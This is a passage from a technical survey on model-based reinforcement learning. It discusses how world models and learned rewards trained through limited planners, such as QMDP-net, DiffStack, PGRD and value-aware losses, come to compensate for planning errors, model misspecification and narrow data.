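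In 2019, Karkus and colleagues found that training through the planner produced similar changes on its own. Their robot could sense only whether the three squares in front of it held obstacles. With prediction-trained models, a full SARSOP planner solved every maze but sometimes needed more than five minutes. With QMDP and prediction-trained models, the robot succeeded in 63.8% of trials and often got stuck, staying still or turning back and forth. After the models were trained through QMDP, success rose to 99.6%, and the average reward was 11.85, close to SARSOP's 11.97. The learned rewards included a large penalty for staying still, and the learned transitions differed from the real ones in ways that broke symmetry.

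The two QMDP systems differed in more than their training. The one trained through the planner had to use a single transition rule for the whole grid and stopped planning after 76 updates. The prediction-trained one had separate transitions for each cell and planned until its values converged. These differences favour the prediction-trained system, which did worse, so they don't explain the gain. But they make it harder to tell which distortions compensated for QMDP and which for the restricted transitions. Training also adjusted the filter, which updates the belief, and nothing forced its output to remain a true belief.

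Another possible explanation is that the network memorised good behaviour from the demonstrator and made little use of its planner. For comparison, Karkus and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on the same demonstrations. These reached the goal in 92.6% of trials when the robot knew its position, but in only 22.2% when it didn't. The researchers say their search for good network designs was basic, so a better network might narrow the gap with the planner-based one. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the planner contributed a lot, even with a false model.

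### What QMDP-net learned from successful demonstrations

QMDP-net, an earlier version of this idea from 2017, combines a filter with QMDP in one network and trains both by imitation. In 29×29 mazes, QMDP-net succeeded in 98.0% of trials, compared with 63.2% for QMDP with the true model. On Hallway2, a navigation problem that other researchers designed to expose QMDP's short-sightedness, success rose from 37.3% to 82.9%.

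The maze result is better evidence of compensation than the Hallway2 result. On Hallway2, a network with convolutional layers and a memory but no planner succeeded in 77.8% of trials, and a basic recurrent network succeeded in 68.0%. Networks could therefore get most of the improvement over QMDP by learning from the demonstrations, even without a planner. In the large mazes, the same two types of network succeeded in fewer than 10% of trials, so the planner and its learned model must account for most of QMDP-net's success there.

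Karkus and colleagues generated the demonstrations by running QMDP on the true model and keeping only the trials that reached the goal. QMDP-net then did better than QMDP. When the researchers also kept the failed trials, QMDP-net did no better than QMDP.

This makes the result less direct than it looks. In the corridor example, the demonstrator behaved better than the planner could with a true model, so matching the demonstrator required a false one. Here, QMDP with the true model produced the demonstrations, so imitating them put little pressure on the network to depart from that model, at least if the network could have represented it. But removing the failed trials removed many of the cases in which the robot stayed still forever, so a model that undervalued staying could fit the remaining data at least as well. It would also do better on new mazes, where the planner gets stuck with the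 true model.

So the improvement depended on someone choosing the good trials. Because the planner was weak, an error in the learned model could be useful, but the filtered demonstrations probably determined which error the network learned. The 2019 study doesn't have this problem, because its demonstrator was a different and much stronger planner.

### Two versions of the same movement

QMDP-net also allows a comparison inside a single network, because its filter and planner each learn their own transition function, a model of how actions move the robot. The filter uses this model to update the belief, and the planner uses it to look ahead. Although the robot has only one set of real movements, forcing the two parts to share one function could make it behave worse in the experiments.

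In an 18×18 grid where actions sometimes fail, the planner's predicted movements for each action didn't match the real ones, but the learned filter produced beliefs that looked reasonable next to the true ones. We would expect this if learned models compensate where the algorithm is weak. The filter's update rule is exact when its model is correct, so a false model is less useful there than in QMDP.

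However, some of the mismatch could be a difference in how the actions are labeled. A final layer translates the planner's values into the robot's actions, so the planner's first action may not correspond to the robot's first action. The comparison also relies on pictures of the learned functions and does not measure how far each one was from the truth.

### Giving the trained model more planning steps

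The previous section described how QMDP-net, which Karkus and colleagues trained with 90 updates on 30×30 grids, lost some success on two of four building maps when its planner went from 180 updates to 450. The full results also allow a comparison with QMDP on the true model:

| Building | Map size | QMDP, true model | QMDP-net, 90 updates | QMDP-net, 180 updates | QMDP-net, 450 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
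| Intel Research Lab | 100×101 | 90.2% | 40.8% | 83.4% | 94.4% |
| Freiburg | 139×57 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| Belgioioso Castle | 151×35 | 95.8% | 60.0% | 90.6% | 95.4% |
| MIT | 41×83 | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.0% | 91.4% |

Extra updates also let information about the goal travel farther, which helps more on some maps than on others. The MIT map has the fewest cells and needed the extra range least, since it already reached 86.2% at the original budget. It also fell the most between 180 and 450 updates, ending up below QMDP with the true model. On the Intel map, which has the most cells, the benefit of the extra range far outweighed any harm from a less accurate model.

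The lengths of the successful trips also fit this explanation. When the number of updates rose from 180 to 450, the average trip grew from 81.1 to 91.4 steps in Freiburg and from 48.5 to 53.8 at MIT. QMDP with the true model needed 66.9 and 42.6 steps. More value iteration on a true model shouldn't make routes longer. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the test has no control, such as a prediction-trained model run with the same three numbers of updates, to separate the effect of the extra range from the effect of using a different number of updates than in training.

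### Errors inserted on purpose

Researchers can also put a known error into a system and see which part changes to correct it. *DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) did this with a self-driving system. A neural network predicts where a nearby vehicle will go over the next three seconds. A planner uses the prediction to choose the best of several candidate paths, and a controller refines the chosen path. Gradients can pass from the refined path back into the prediction network, the only part trained in this experiment. The data came from 1,000 recorded driving scenes in Boston and Singapore.

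The researchers shifted all of the prediction network's training targets by one metre. They trained one network on these targets alone and another on the same targets plus a loss on the planned path. They measured each plan by its cost given what the other vehicle actually did. Lower is better, and zero matches the result of ignoring the other vehicle.

| Training of the prediction network | Average position error | Cost of the plan (×0.01) |
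|---|---|---|
| Correct targets | 1.32 m | −1.61 |
| Shifted targets | 3.64 m | 3.13 |
| Shifted targets and planning loss | 2.01 m | −1.61 |
| None (planner given the true future) | 0 m | −2.25 |

When the network was trained on shifted targets alone, the planner did worse with its predictions than without them. Adding the planning loss brought the cost of the plans back to what it had been with correct targets. It also removed about 70% of the extra prediction error, even though the shifted targets were still training the network toward wrong predictions.

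In the driving experiment, training through the planner made the model more accurate. The data contained errors, but the planning loss compared each plan with the vehicle's true path, so the changes that improved the plans also moved the model closer to the truth. The same process made the maze models less accurate because the error there was in the planner and the data were correct. The driving experiment therefore shows that a model will compensate for errors elsewhere in the system, but it doesn't test a deliberately weakened planner.

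Separate runs without the shifted targets show the opposite effect, though it is mild. When Karkus and colleagues made the planning and control losses five times heavier, the planner chose better candidate paths, but the average position error rose from 1.27 to 1.64 metres. The final cost went from −1.86 to −1.89, which is within the noise.

With the prediction loss removed entirely, the position error was 1.37 metres, close to the 1.32 metres of ordinary prediction training. But the network's estimates of its own uncertainty became very poor. The cost of a plan doesn't depend on how spread out the predictions are, so training left these estimates under-determined rather than distorting them to compensate for the planner.

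### Tests since 2025

No replication of the 2017 or 2019 experiments appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. A larger study would be valuable because both used small simulated worlds and trained by imitation, and most of the false transitions and rewards were described in words rather than measured. The ideal test would vary only the planner's budget in a more complex environment and report how the model's prediction errors changed.

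The most relevant recent work comes from process engineering. Mayfrank, Dernek and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for eNMPC*, trained a model through a fixed controller for a simulated plant that makes liquid nitrogen. The controller tries to use electricity when it is cheap without breaking the plant's operating limits. The simulator has 119 variables that change over time and 2,327 others that follow from them. The learned model summarises the plant in ten numbers, $z_t$, and predicts them with a linear rule:

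$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t$$

where $u_t$ contains the four control settings. A linear rule makes the planning problem easy to solve. The researchers first fitted the model to simulated data and then refined it with reinforcement learning, passing gradients through the controller. The training signal was the reward in the simulated plant, so this study doesn't depend on a demonstrator.

Three of the five training runs improved substantially. In a three-day test, the original model saved 1% of electricity costs but broke an operating limit in 16.3% of the time steps. The best refined model saved 2% and broke no limits. These results support the claim that training through a planner can improve control in a larger system, but they give less evidence about why. The controller had a very small model of a complicated plant, so the refinement may have compensated for the model's limited capacity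 rather than for the planner. Mayfrank and colleagues also tightened the operating limits slightly for the training, which makes the controller more cautious whatever the model predicts. The results cover rewards, savings and broken limits, but not the refined model's prediction error.

*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), an experiment on predicting traffic, gives a closer parallel to the changed planning budget. It trains a network that predicts a path, follows it for a while, and then predicts again from the new position. When gradients could flow through the part already travelled, each network had its fewest collisions at exactly the interval between predictions that it had trained with. Networks trained with those gradients blocked also worked well with more frequent predictions. The paper suggests that the gradients let a network adjust an early prediction to make the next one easier, instead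 of correcting its mistakes. The network predicts paths directly, without a separate planner, so this is a related effect rather than a replication. The experiment does include the control that the QMDP-net test lacked, because the networks with and without blocked gradients differed in no other way.

*VPFlow* (2026) trains a model to predict how a learned summary of the state will change, but the training objective is only to get the resulting value right, meaning how close the agent is to its goal. Over 16 predicted steps, the model's summaries were farther from the real ones than those of a model trained to match them, but its values were more accurate and the agent reached the goal. The training doesn't pass through a planner, so an objective based on usefulness can produce a less accurate model even when the model isn't compensating for a weak planner.

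Short horizons are still a practical problem. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead succeeded in 30% of trials, even though it observed the real outcome and replanned after every step. It succeeded in 52% when it looked thirty steps ahead. The conditions for compensation therefore still exist, but in many current systems it can't occur because the world model isn't trained through the planner. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), for example, freezes the world model and trains the planner instead.

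Other methods train through the controller but keep fitting the model to data. *Beyond Planning* (2026) does this for a self-driving system, refitting its vehicle model to data from the learned controller's driving. *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Differentiable MPC* (2026) compares training with and without this fitting. After 20 episodes, the controller trained with it had half the control cost of the one trained without it. In that system, a more accurate model also gave better gradients for training the controller, so accuracy and performance improved together.

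## Does a learned reward absorb the planner's limits too?

Several of the models trained through a weak planner had false rewards as well as false transitions, such as the large penalty for standing still that helped a robot cope with QMDP. Between 2010 and 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan studied a simpler case, in which training improves the planner's behaviour by adjusting only the reward. The transitions come from a simulator, counts of what the agent has observed, or a model the researchers fixed in advance. These experiments show how much a reward can compensate for by itself.

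### The optimal reward problem

A reward function usually does two jobs. It measures how well the agent has done, and it guides the agent's choices. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. The objective reward $R_O$ measures success by the designer's standard. The internal reward $R$ is the one the agent uses to choose actions. If $T$ is the transition model and $A$ is the planner, the designer has to solve

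$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; J_O\big(A(T, R)\big)$$

where $J_O$ is the objective reward that the agent collects and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that the designer is willing to consider. This is the optimal reward problem. If $\mathcal{R}$ includes $R_O$, the best internal reward can't do worse than $R_O$. It can do better only when an agent that plans with $R_O$ fails to collect as much of it as possible.

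Singh and colleagues were thinking of evolution, where the objective is reproductive success but animals also find play and exploration rewarding, even though these help them reproduce only indirectly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the idea to artificial agents with limited computation. They conjectured that a limited agent will often do better with an internal reward that differs from the designer's reward, $R_O$, and that an unlimited agent will gain nothing from one. They supported this with experiments rather than a proof, although the second part is easy to accept, since an unlimited agent can maximise $R_O$ directly.

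Their test of planning depth used a simulated bird in a 3×3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three corridors that connect only at the left, with a worm at the right end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The objective reward is 1 for each worm. A planner needs to look eight steps ahead to be sure of finding a reward from any position, and with a shorter horizon the bird often has to choose at random.

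The internal reward added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently:

$$R(s,a) = \beta_E \,[\text{the bird has just eaten}] + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. With a positive $\beta_c$, the bird searches the corridors systematically until the worm comes within its horizon. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights at every depth from 0 to 9. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan at all, or at depths 8 and 9, where the objective reward was already enough. It helped greatly at depths 1 to 7. At some depths, the bird with the bonus did at least as well as a bird without it that looked two steps further ahead.

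In a second experiment, the bird had an unlimited horizon but could see the worm only when they were in the same cell. Its model wrongly treated what the bird could see as the complete state, so it predicted worms wherever the bird had found them before. In a version with lifetimes of 10,000 steps, Singh and colleagues found that a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate 1.1 worms on average. Moving at random yielded 60.5 worms, and the best internal reward yielded 408.7. Over longer runs, Sorg and colleagues measured 75 worms per 1,000 steps with the best reward, still fewer than the 115 for an agent that kept track of where the worm might be.

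### Learning the reward by gradient

These studies found good rewards by trying many candidates. Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* replaced that search with policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), an algorithm that improves the reward while the agent acts. In its basic form, PGRD changes only the reward parameters $\theta$ and keeps the transition model, planning depth and discount factor fixed.

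At each step, the planner starts from $Q^0 = R$ and applies $d$ updates of value iteration to the current reward, which gives the action values $Q^d(s,a;\theta)$. The agent then samples an action from a softmax, $\mu(a|s) \propto e^{\tau Q^d(s,a;\theta)}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly it favours the action with the highest value.

Next, the algorithm works out how a small change in $\theta$ would have changed the probability of the chosen action:

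$$\nabla_\theta \log \mu(a|s) = \tau \Big[ \nabla_\theta Q^d(s,a) - \sum_b \mu(b|s)\, \nabla_\theta Q^d(s,b) \Big]$$

The planner can compute $Q^d$ and its gradient together because they use almost the same updates. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient with respect to each weight is the discounted sum of that feature along the planner's best path.

Finally, the algorithm adds this gradient to a running total $z$, in which older decisions gradually fade, and updates the reward:

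$$z \leftarrow \beta z + \nabla_\theta \log \mu(a|s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, z$$

$r$ is the objective reward the agent has just received, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ controls how quickly $z$ fades. A decision still gets some credit, through $z$, for a good result that arrives several steps later. The full version also has a small term that keeps $\theta$ from growing without limit.

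The four-cell corridor from earlier, where walking is worth 8.1 but a two-step planner prefers the reward of 1, shows what this does. Let the model have a learned bonus $\theta$ for arriving in cell 2. The planned value of walking is then $0.9\theta$. With $\tau = 1$ and no bonus, the agent walks 27% of the time. The expected return rises at a rate of

$$(8.1 - 1) \times 0.9 \times 0.27 \times 0.73 \approx 1.26$$

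per unit of $\theta$, so training increases the bonus. Once $\theta$ passes 1.11, walking has the higher planned value. Further increases only make the agent more consistent, and nothing in the return favours a bonus of 9, which would make the planned value correct. The return therefore tells training that the bonus should be large, but not what the number should mean.

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD on a slightly noisier version of the worm problem. They counted depth differently, so a six-step planner was unlimited. The bird learned its transition model by counting observed moves. When the reward was a table with a separate adjustable number for every combination of observation and action, planners of all depths approached the best possible return. When the reward had only a few weights, including two for recency, planners with depths below 3 ended up with lower returns, but those with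 depths of 3 to 5 reached the best return sooner than with the full table.

They also gave the bird a fixed, false model with no walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but planners of every depth they tried still approached the best return. The theory explains how this is possible. If $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the true long-run values, an unlimited planner with any transition model $T$ will compute $Q^*$ exactly if its reward is

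$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

Writing out $Q^*$ in terms of the real transitions $P$ turns this into

$$R(s,a) = R_O(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s,a) - T(s'|s,a)\big] V^*(s')$$

The first term is the goal, and the second corrects errors in the transition model. If the model predicts that the bird can pass through a wall to a better cell, the second term is a penalty equal to the discounted gain in value that the model wrongly predicts. When $T$ is correct, the second term is zero. A planner with no lookahead needs a different correction because it picks the action with the largest reward. One reward that works for it is $Q^*$, which already accounts for future rewards.

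A good reward can therefore compensate for a bad model, so good behaviour after training is not evidence that the transitions are right. In the run without walls, the planner that ignored the model learned fastest, so planning with the model slowed learning and the reward had to make up for it.

### A learned bonus for Atari games

Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) applied PGRD to 25 Atari games in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Their planner was UCT, a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search. It used the game emulator as its model, so the transitions were exact and any failure came from the search. Before each move, the planner simulated 100 trajectories of 100 frames. The agent chose an action every fourth frame, so the search looked 25 choices ahead.

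The internal reward was the change in score plus a bonus from a neural network that took the last four screens as input and had one output for each action. Training changed only the network. The gradient passes back from the chosen action to every simulated reward that contributed to its value, but it is computed as if the simulated trajectories were fixed, although a different bonus would have led the search down different branches. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, had already used this shortcut for UCT, arguing that the choice of branches stops mattering when the number of trajectories is unlimited, but with 100 trajectories it is only an approximation. The original PGRD was also too noisy for a large network, so Guo and colleagues subtracted the running average of the reward from each reward before using it.

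After at most 5,000 games or a million steps of training, the bonus significantly improved the average score in 18 of the 25 games, and in four of them the score rose more than tenfold. But computing the bonus increased the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, and the designer could have used the extra time for more search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran two searches without the bonus, one with twice the depth and one with twice as many trajectories. Both took slightly longer per decision than the search with the bonus. The table gives average scores for the four games with the largest gains and two others.

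| Game | Original search | With learned bonus | Twice the depth | Twice the trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Demon Attack | 5,696 | 121,472 | 72,968 | 67,166 |
| Q\*bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 | 1,516 |

The bonus beat the better of the two larger searches in 15 of the 18 games it had improved. The exceptions were Asterix, Space Invaders and Robotank. In Breakout, doubling the depth gave much of the same improvement, so the bonus largely made up for the search's limited computation. In StarGunner and Q\*bert, doubling the search helped little, so the bonus must have supplied information that even the larger searches didn't find.

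This comparison equalises the time per decision but not the amount of experience. The bonus was learned over thousands of games, while the larger searches learned nothing from one game to the next. Guo and colleagues also didn't test the network without the search. Since the network has an output for every action, it could have learned to choose good actions on its own, with the search adding little. Sorg and colleagues did test this in the worm problem by including PGRD at depth 0, which ignores the model. Deeper planning improved the return when the model was correct.

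The bonuses that Guo and colleagues examined penalised moves that could lead to harm later. In one Ms. Pac-Man position, the network gave a negative bonus to moves that would keep the player heading towards an enemy. In Q\*bert, it penalised a move that could take the character off the edge of the pyramid. The score doesn't change during the fall, which lasts so long that a limited search can miss the lost life at the end.

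### Shaping and leaf values

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, changes the reward but is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. It adds $\gamma L(s') - L(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $L$ is any function of the state. The reward $R_L$ in the earlier corridor example had this form. Over an unlimited future, the added terms cancel except for $-L(s)$, so the value of every action in state $s$ changes by the same amount and the ranking of the actions stays the same.

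Sorg describes a case without this protection, in which two researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. The agent rode in circles, collecting the bonus when it headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty when it headed away. Potential-based shaping would have penalised riding away as much as it rewarded riding towards the goal, apart from discounting.

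The same guarantee limits what shaping can do, because the cancellation works for any transition model, including a false one. The bird that saw the worm only when they were in the same cell had a false model and an unlimited horizon, so shaping would have left its choices unchanged and the bird still stuck. Singh and colleagues argue that preserving the optimal policy is of limited use to an agent that can't reach that policy. The recency bonus worked because it changed which actions the planner computed as optimal.

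Shaping does change the behaviour of a planner with a short horizon, in the same way as a leaf value. Like a leaf value, it can correct the short horizon but not errors elsewhere in the tree. Sorg and colleagues found unrestricted, or free, rewards more effective for those errors.

One such error comes from comparing noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but the search's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger of the two estimates averages 0.5, so taking the maximum makes the state look better than it is. UCT's averages also include the results of early trajectories, which contain poor moves. In a deterministic maze with pits, where sampling the next state introduced no error, Sorg found that leaf values helped a 15-step search less than a 5-step search. Learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour at both depths.

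Sorg also compared the two methods in the board game Othello, using the same 64 features for both, one for each square. The only difference was that the shaping version subtracted the value of the position before each move, so that the terms cancelled. Sorg reports that free rewards again outperformed leaf values, which suggests that the gain came from the freedom to judge whole paths rather than from a richer description of the board.

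### Reading the goal from a learned reward

A reward trained this way combines the designer's goal with a correction for a particular agent, and the correction can outweigh the goal. When the bird couldn't see the worm from a distance, its best reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency. Repeating an action after two steps earned a bonus of 0.49, more than three times the reward for a worm. Someone who took this reward literally would conclude that the bird was mainly meant to vary its actions, although its designer cared only about worms.

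The correction can even make the internal reward rank outcomes in the opposite order from the designer. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent could eat bait, worth 0.04 to the designer, or learn the longer routine of carrying bait to a pond and eating a fish, worth 1. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but had too little time left to benefit, so the best internal reward strongly favored eating bait and strongly penalized eating fish. At 26,000 steps, the best internal reward favored fish and penalized bait, although the designer's preference had not changed. This agent learned by trial and error without a planner, so it was limited by time rather than lookahead, but the example shows how sharply the best reward can depend on an agent's limits.

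The planning experiments give less evidence about what happens when the budget changes after training. Sorg and colleagues optimised a separate reward for each depth, and Guo and colleagues tested each bonus only with the search settings used to train it. A more powerful search might work badly with a bonus that already accounts for distant dangers, as the three-step planner did when it counted both the corridor's false reward and the real one.

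Some corrections do carry over to a new environment. In one of the 2010 experiments, the bird's model was unreliable in a dark room. The best reward penalised places where the model's predictions had been wrong, so the bird learned to walk around the room. With the same reward in a different grid, where a fan blew it off course in a way its model couldn't represent, the bird ate 78 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 81 under a reward tuned for that grid and 34 under the objective reward. The correction addressed a limitation of the model that mattered in both environments.

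It is hard to separate the goal from the correction without a record of the objective reward. The equation for a false transition model gives one internal reward for each state and action, but many combinations of goal and correction add up to the same number. Knowing the planner and its budget rules out some combinations but doesn't always leave just one, since any bonus above 1.11 gave the corridor agent the same preferred action. Inferring a person's goals from behaviour raises a similar problem when the person plans imperfectly.

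Guo and colleagues' design avoids much of this difficulty because it keeps the game score, which defines the goal, separate from the learned bonus, which indicates what the search misses. Training only the reward also protects the transition model. In the worm problem with full observation, the bird's transition model became quite accurate within about 1,500 steps, while PGRD changed the reward to suit the planner. A designer who later installs a better planner can replace the learned reward with the objective one and keep the transition model.

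## Is the planner at fault, or the model's capacity and the training data?

A weak planner is only one possible reason that a false model controls an agent well. This can also happen with a perfect planner if the model is too simple for its environment, if many different models get the same score, or if the training data cover only part of the environment. Each cause needs a different fix, so engineers need a way to tell them apart.

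### Four causes and a test

The earlier sections dealt mainly with planner error, where the planner chooses poor actions even with the true model, and a false model offsets the mistake. A model can also be wrong because it is misspecified, meaning that it belongs to a class too restricted to contain the truth, such as one that leaves out friction. Every model in that class is wrong somewhere, and training for control favours the errors that reduce reward the least. If many models score equally well, the problem is under-determined, and the errors in the learned model depend on accidents such as its starting parameters. If the data is narrow, the model may be accurate where the agent has been and almost arbitrary elsewhere.

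To find the cause, an engineer can change one part of the system, train again and hold the rest fixed. The useful measurements are the model's prediction error and the advantage in behaviour that training through the planner has over prediction training. In clear-cut cases, the definitions imply the following results:

| Cause | Exact planner | Larger model | Broader data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner error | Advantage disappears | Advantage remains | Advantage remains |
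| Misspecified model | Advantage remains | Advantage disappears | Advantage remains |
| Under-determination | Model errors remain | Model errors remain or grow | Model errors shrink if the new data rule out some models |
| Narrow data | Behaviour may get worse | Little change | Model errors shrink and behaviour improves |

The engineer has to measure behaviour as well as prediction accuracy. A model retrained through an exact planner may still be inaccurate because it is under-determined, and someone who looked only at prediction error might conclude that the planner had never been the problem.

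If a simulator is available, a quicker test is to run the planner on the true model. An exact planner can't do better with any other model, so if the planner does worse with the true model than with the learned one, the planner is at fault. This happened with QMDP in the 2017 maze experiment. If the planner does better with the true model, the learned model is limiting its performance. If it does equally well with both, any errors in the learned model probably come from under-determination.

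### A model too small for its environment

Suppose a risky action leads to state A, worth 10, with probability 60%, and to state B, worth 0, with probability 40%. Ignoring discounting, the action is worth 6 on average, so the agent should prefer a safe action worth 7. If the model can predict only one next state, training it to predict accurately teaches it to predict A, because A is more likely. The planner, which makes no mistakes in this example, then values the risky action at 10 and chooses it. If some unrelated state C happens to be worth 6, a model that always predicts C after the risky action is wrong every time but gives the planner exactly the right value.

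Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training objective on this idea. For a known value function $V$, the value-aware loss of a model $\hat P$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_V(\hat P) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\Big(\sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s,a) - \hat P(s'|s,a)\big]\,V(s')\Big)^2\Big]$$

where the average runs over the states and actions in the data. For the risky action, the model that predicts A has a loss of $(10-6)^2 = 16$, and the model that predicts C has a loss of 0. When the loss is zero for every state and action, as *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, the model produces the same value update as the environment would.

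The agent doesn't know $V$ while it is learning the model, so the original method minimises the worst loss over a set of possible value functions, which can be a hard optimisation problem. Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* instead minimises the loss for the value function that the planner has just computed, and refits the model before each update of value iteration.

An accurate model does well on this loss too. Farahmand's argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which prediction training reduces:

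$$\Big|\sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s,a) - \hat P(s'|s,a)\big]\,V(s')\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)}\;\max_{s'}|V(s')|$$

A small prediction error guarantees a small error in the value update, but the reverse doesn't hold. If every state has the same value, the value-aware loss is zero for every model, however inaccurate.

Farahmand also proves an error bound that separates capacity from the amount of data. Leaving out constants, with high probability the squared error of the fitted model is at most

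$$\min_{P' \in \mathcal{M}} \big\|(P' - P)V\big\|^2 \;+\; O\!\left(n^{-1/(1+\alpha)}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model class, $n$ is the number of samples and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, grows with the richness of the class. More data reduce only the term on the right. The term on the left is the error of the best model in the class, and only a better class can reduce it. Because the bound measures error on the same distribution that supplied the data, it gives no guarantee about states that the data missed.

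Value-aware training doesn't compensate for a short horizon. In the four-cell corridor, cells 1 and 2 have true values of 9 and 10. The model that repaired the two-step planner has a 68.4% chance of a double step. From cell 0, its expected next value is therefore 9.684, while the environment's is 9. The value-aware loss penalizes this difference, which pushes the model back towards single steps. Two correct planning updates are still too few, so the agent would keep taking the reward of 1. Inaccurate models in this line of research are therefore not evidence that training compensates for a short horizon.

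The practical results are mixed. Farahmand and colleagues compared their loss with maximum likelihood on one simple problem. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that adding value-aware losses directly to existing algorithms worked well only on easy control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Good results on simulated walking and swimming robots required a modified algorithm. Vector Institute's *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents a later version of the loss that gives more weight to the parts of the state where the value changes quickly. It explains that a value-based loss should matter most when the model is too small or the state contains details irrelevant to the task. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise reports that the main benefit comes when the model can't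 fully represent the environment.

However, extra capacity doesn't guarantee a true model. If we let the model in the gambling example predict probabilities, it can represent the true 60–40 split, but always predicting C still has a loss of zero. The model is no longer misspecified, but the loss under-determines it. Similar under-determination may explain the inaccurate states in VPFlow, whose training objective covered only values.

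### Imitation with the right and wrong physics

Amos and colleagues come closer to the test in the table because they ran imitation experiments both with and without the true physics in the model class. Both the expert and the learner used model predictive control.

The simplest experiment used a linear system with three state variables and three controls. The learner was given the expert's costs, control limits and five-step horizon, and had to learn only the dynamics. It saw the expert's actions but no next states. Training through the controller still recovered the expert's dynamics. Five steps is a short horizon, but the expert planned with the same one, so a false model had no advantage over the true one. When the training signal comes from a demonstrator, planner error matters only if the demonstrator plans differently from the learner.

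The next experiment used a pendulum whose mass, length and gravity were the only unknowns, so the learner could reach the true model by adjusting them. Training through the controller imitated the expert about as well as fitting next states did.

The methods gave different results in the experiment from the opening section, where the learner's model left out the damping and wind. Both methods had to distort the parameters they could change, and they did so differently. Since the kind of planner stayed the same, the missing physics is the best explanation for the difference. The evidence is limited to a simple pendulum, though, and the comparison measured imitation rather than reward.

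Nikishin and colleagues also designed their method for misspecified models. They differentiate at the solution of the value iteration equation, so the model has no short planning horizon to compensate for. Any advantage over prediction training must therefore have another cause, probably the model's limited capacity.

### A wrong model with the right costs

In *Data-Driven Economic NMPC Using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Gros and Zanon showed that a model predictive controller with a wrong model can still act optimally if its costs are adjusted to compensate for the model's errors. In terms of rewards, the controller only needs $V^*$ as its leaf value and the adjusted reward from the previous section, which is $Q^*(s,a)$ minus the discounted next-state value under the wrong model.

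At the last step of the plan, the controller adds the discounted leaf value to this reward. The predicted next-state value cancels, leaving $Q^*(s,a)$. Maximizing over actions gives $V^*(s)$, so the same cancellation happens at each earlier step. The controller therefore computes the correct values at any horizon, as long as the sums are finite.

In the corridor with the false double steps, moving right would earn −0.62 in cell 0, 6.16 in cell 1 and 10 in cell 2. Combined with the correct leaf values, these rewards produce perfect planning even though the model is false.

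This method requires $Q^*$ and $V^*$, which already solve the control problem, so engineers have to learn the adjusted costs from experience. Amos and colleagues mention a related system that learns an extra cost term so that a short-horizon controller behaves like a longer-horizon one. Adjustable costs can therefore hide either a short horizon or a misspecified model. An engineer who wants to know which is present should hold the costs fixed during the test.

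*All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) gives conditions on the model itself, so that decisions based on its predictions are optimal. One sufficient condition follows from the value iteration equation. If the rewards are correct and the planner is exact, the policy is optimal whenever

$$\sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s') + c$$

for every state and action, with the same constant $c$ throughout. A constant error raises every action's value equally and leaves their order unchanged. With $c = 0$, the condition is a value-aware loss of zero for $V^*$.

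In a linear system with quadratic costs and steady random noise, a model that predicts only the average next state ignores the noise. The controller still acts optimally, because $V^*$ is quadratic and the omission changes every next-state value by the same amount. In the gambling example, predicting A overrates the risky action by 4 but values the safe one correctly, which reverses their order. The condition that errors be equal isn't necessary, because some uneven errors are too small to change which action is best. It also doesn't apply to a planner that stops early.

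### Good predictions and poor control

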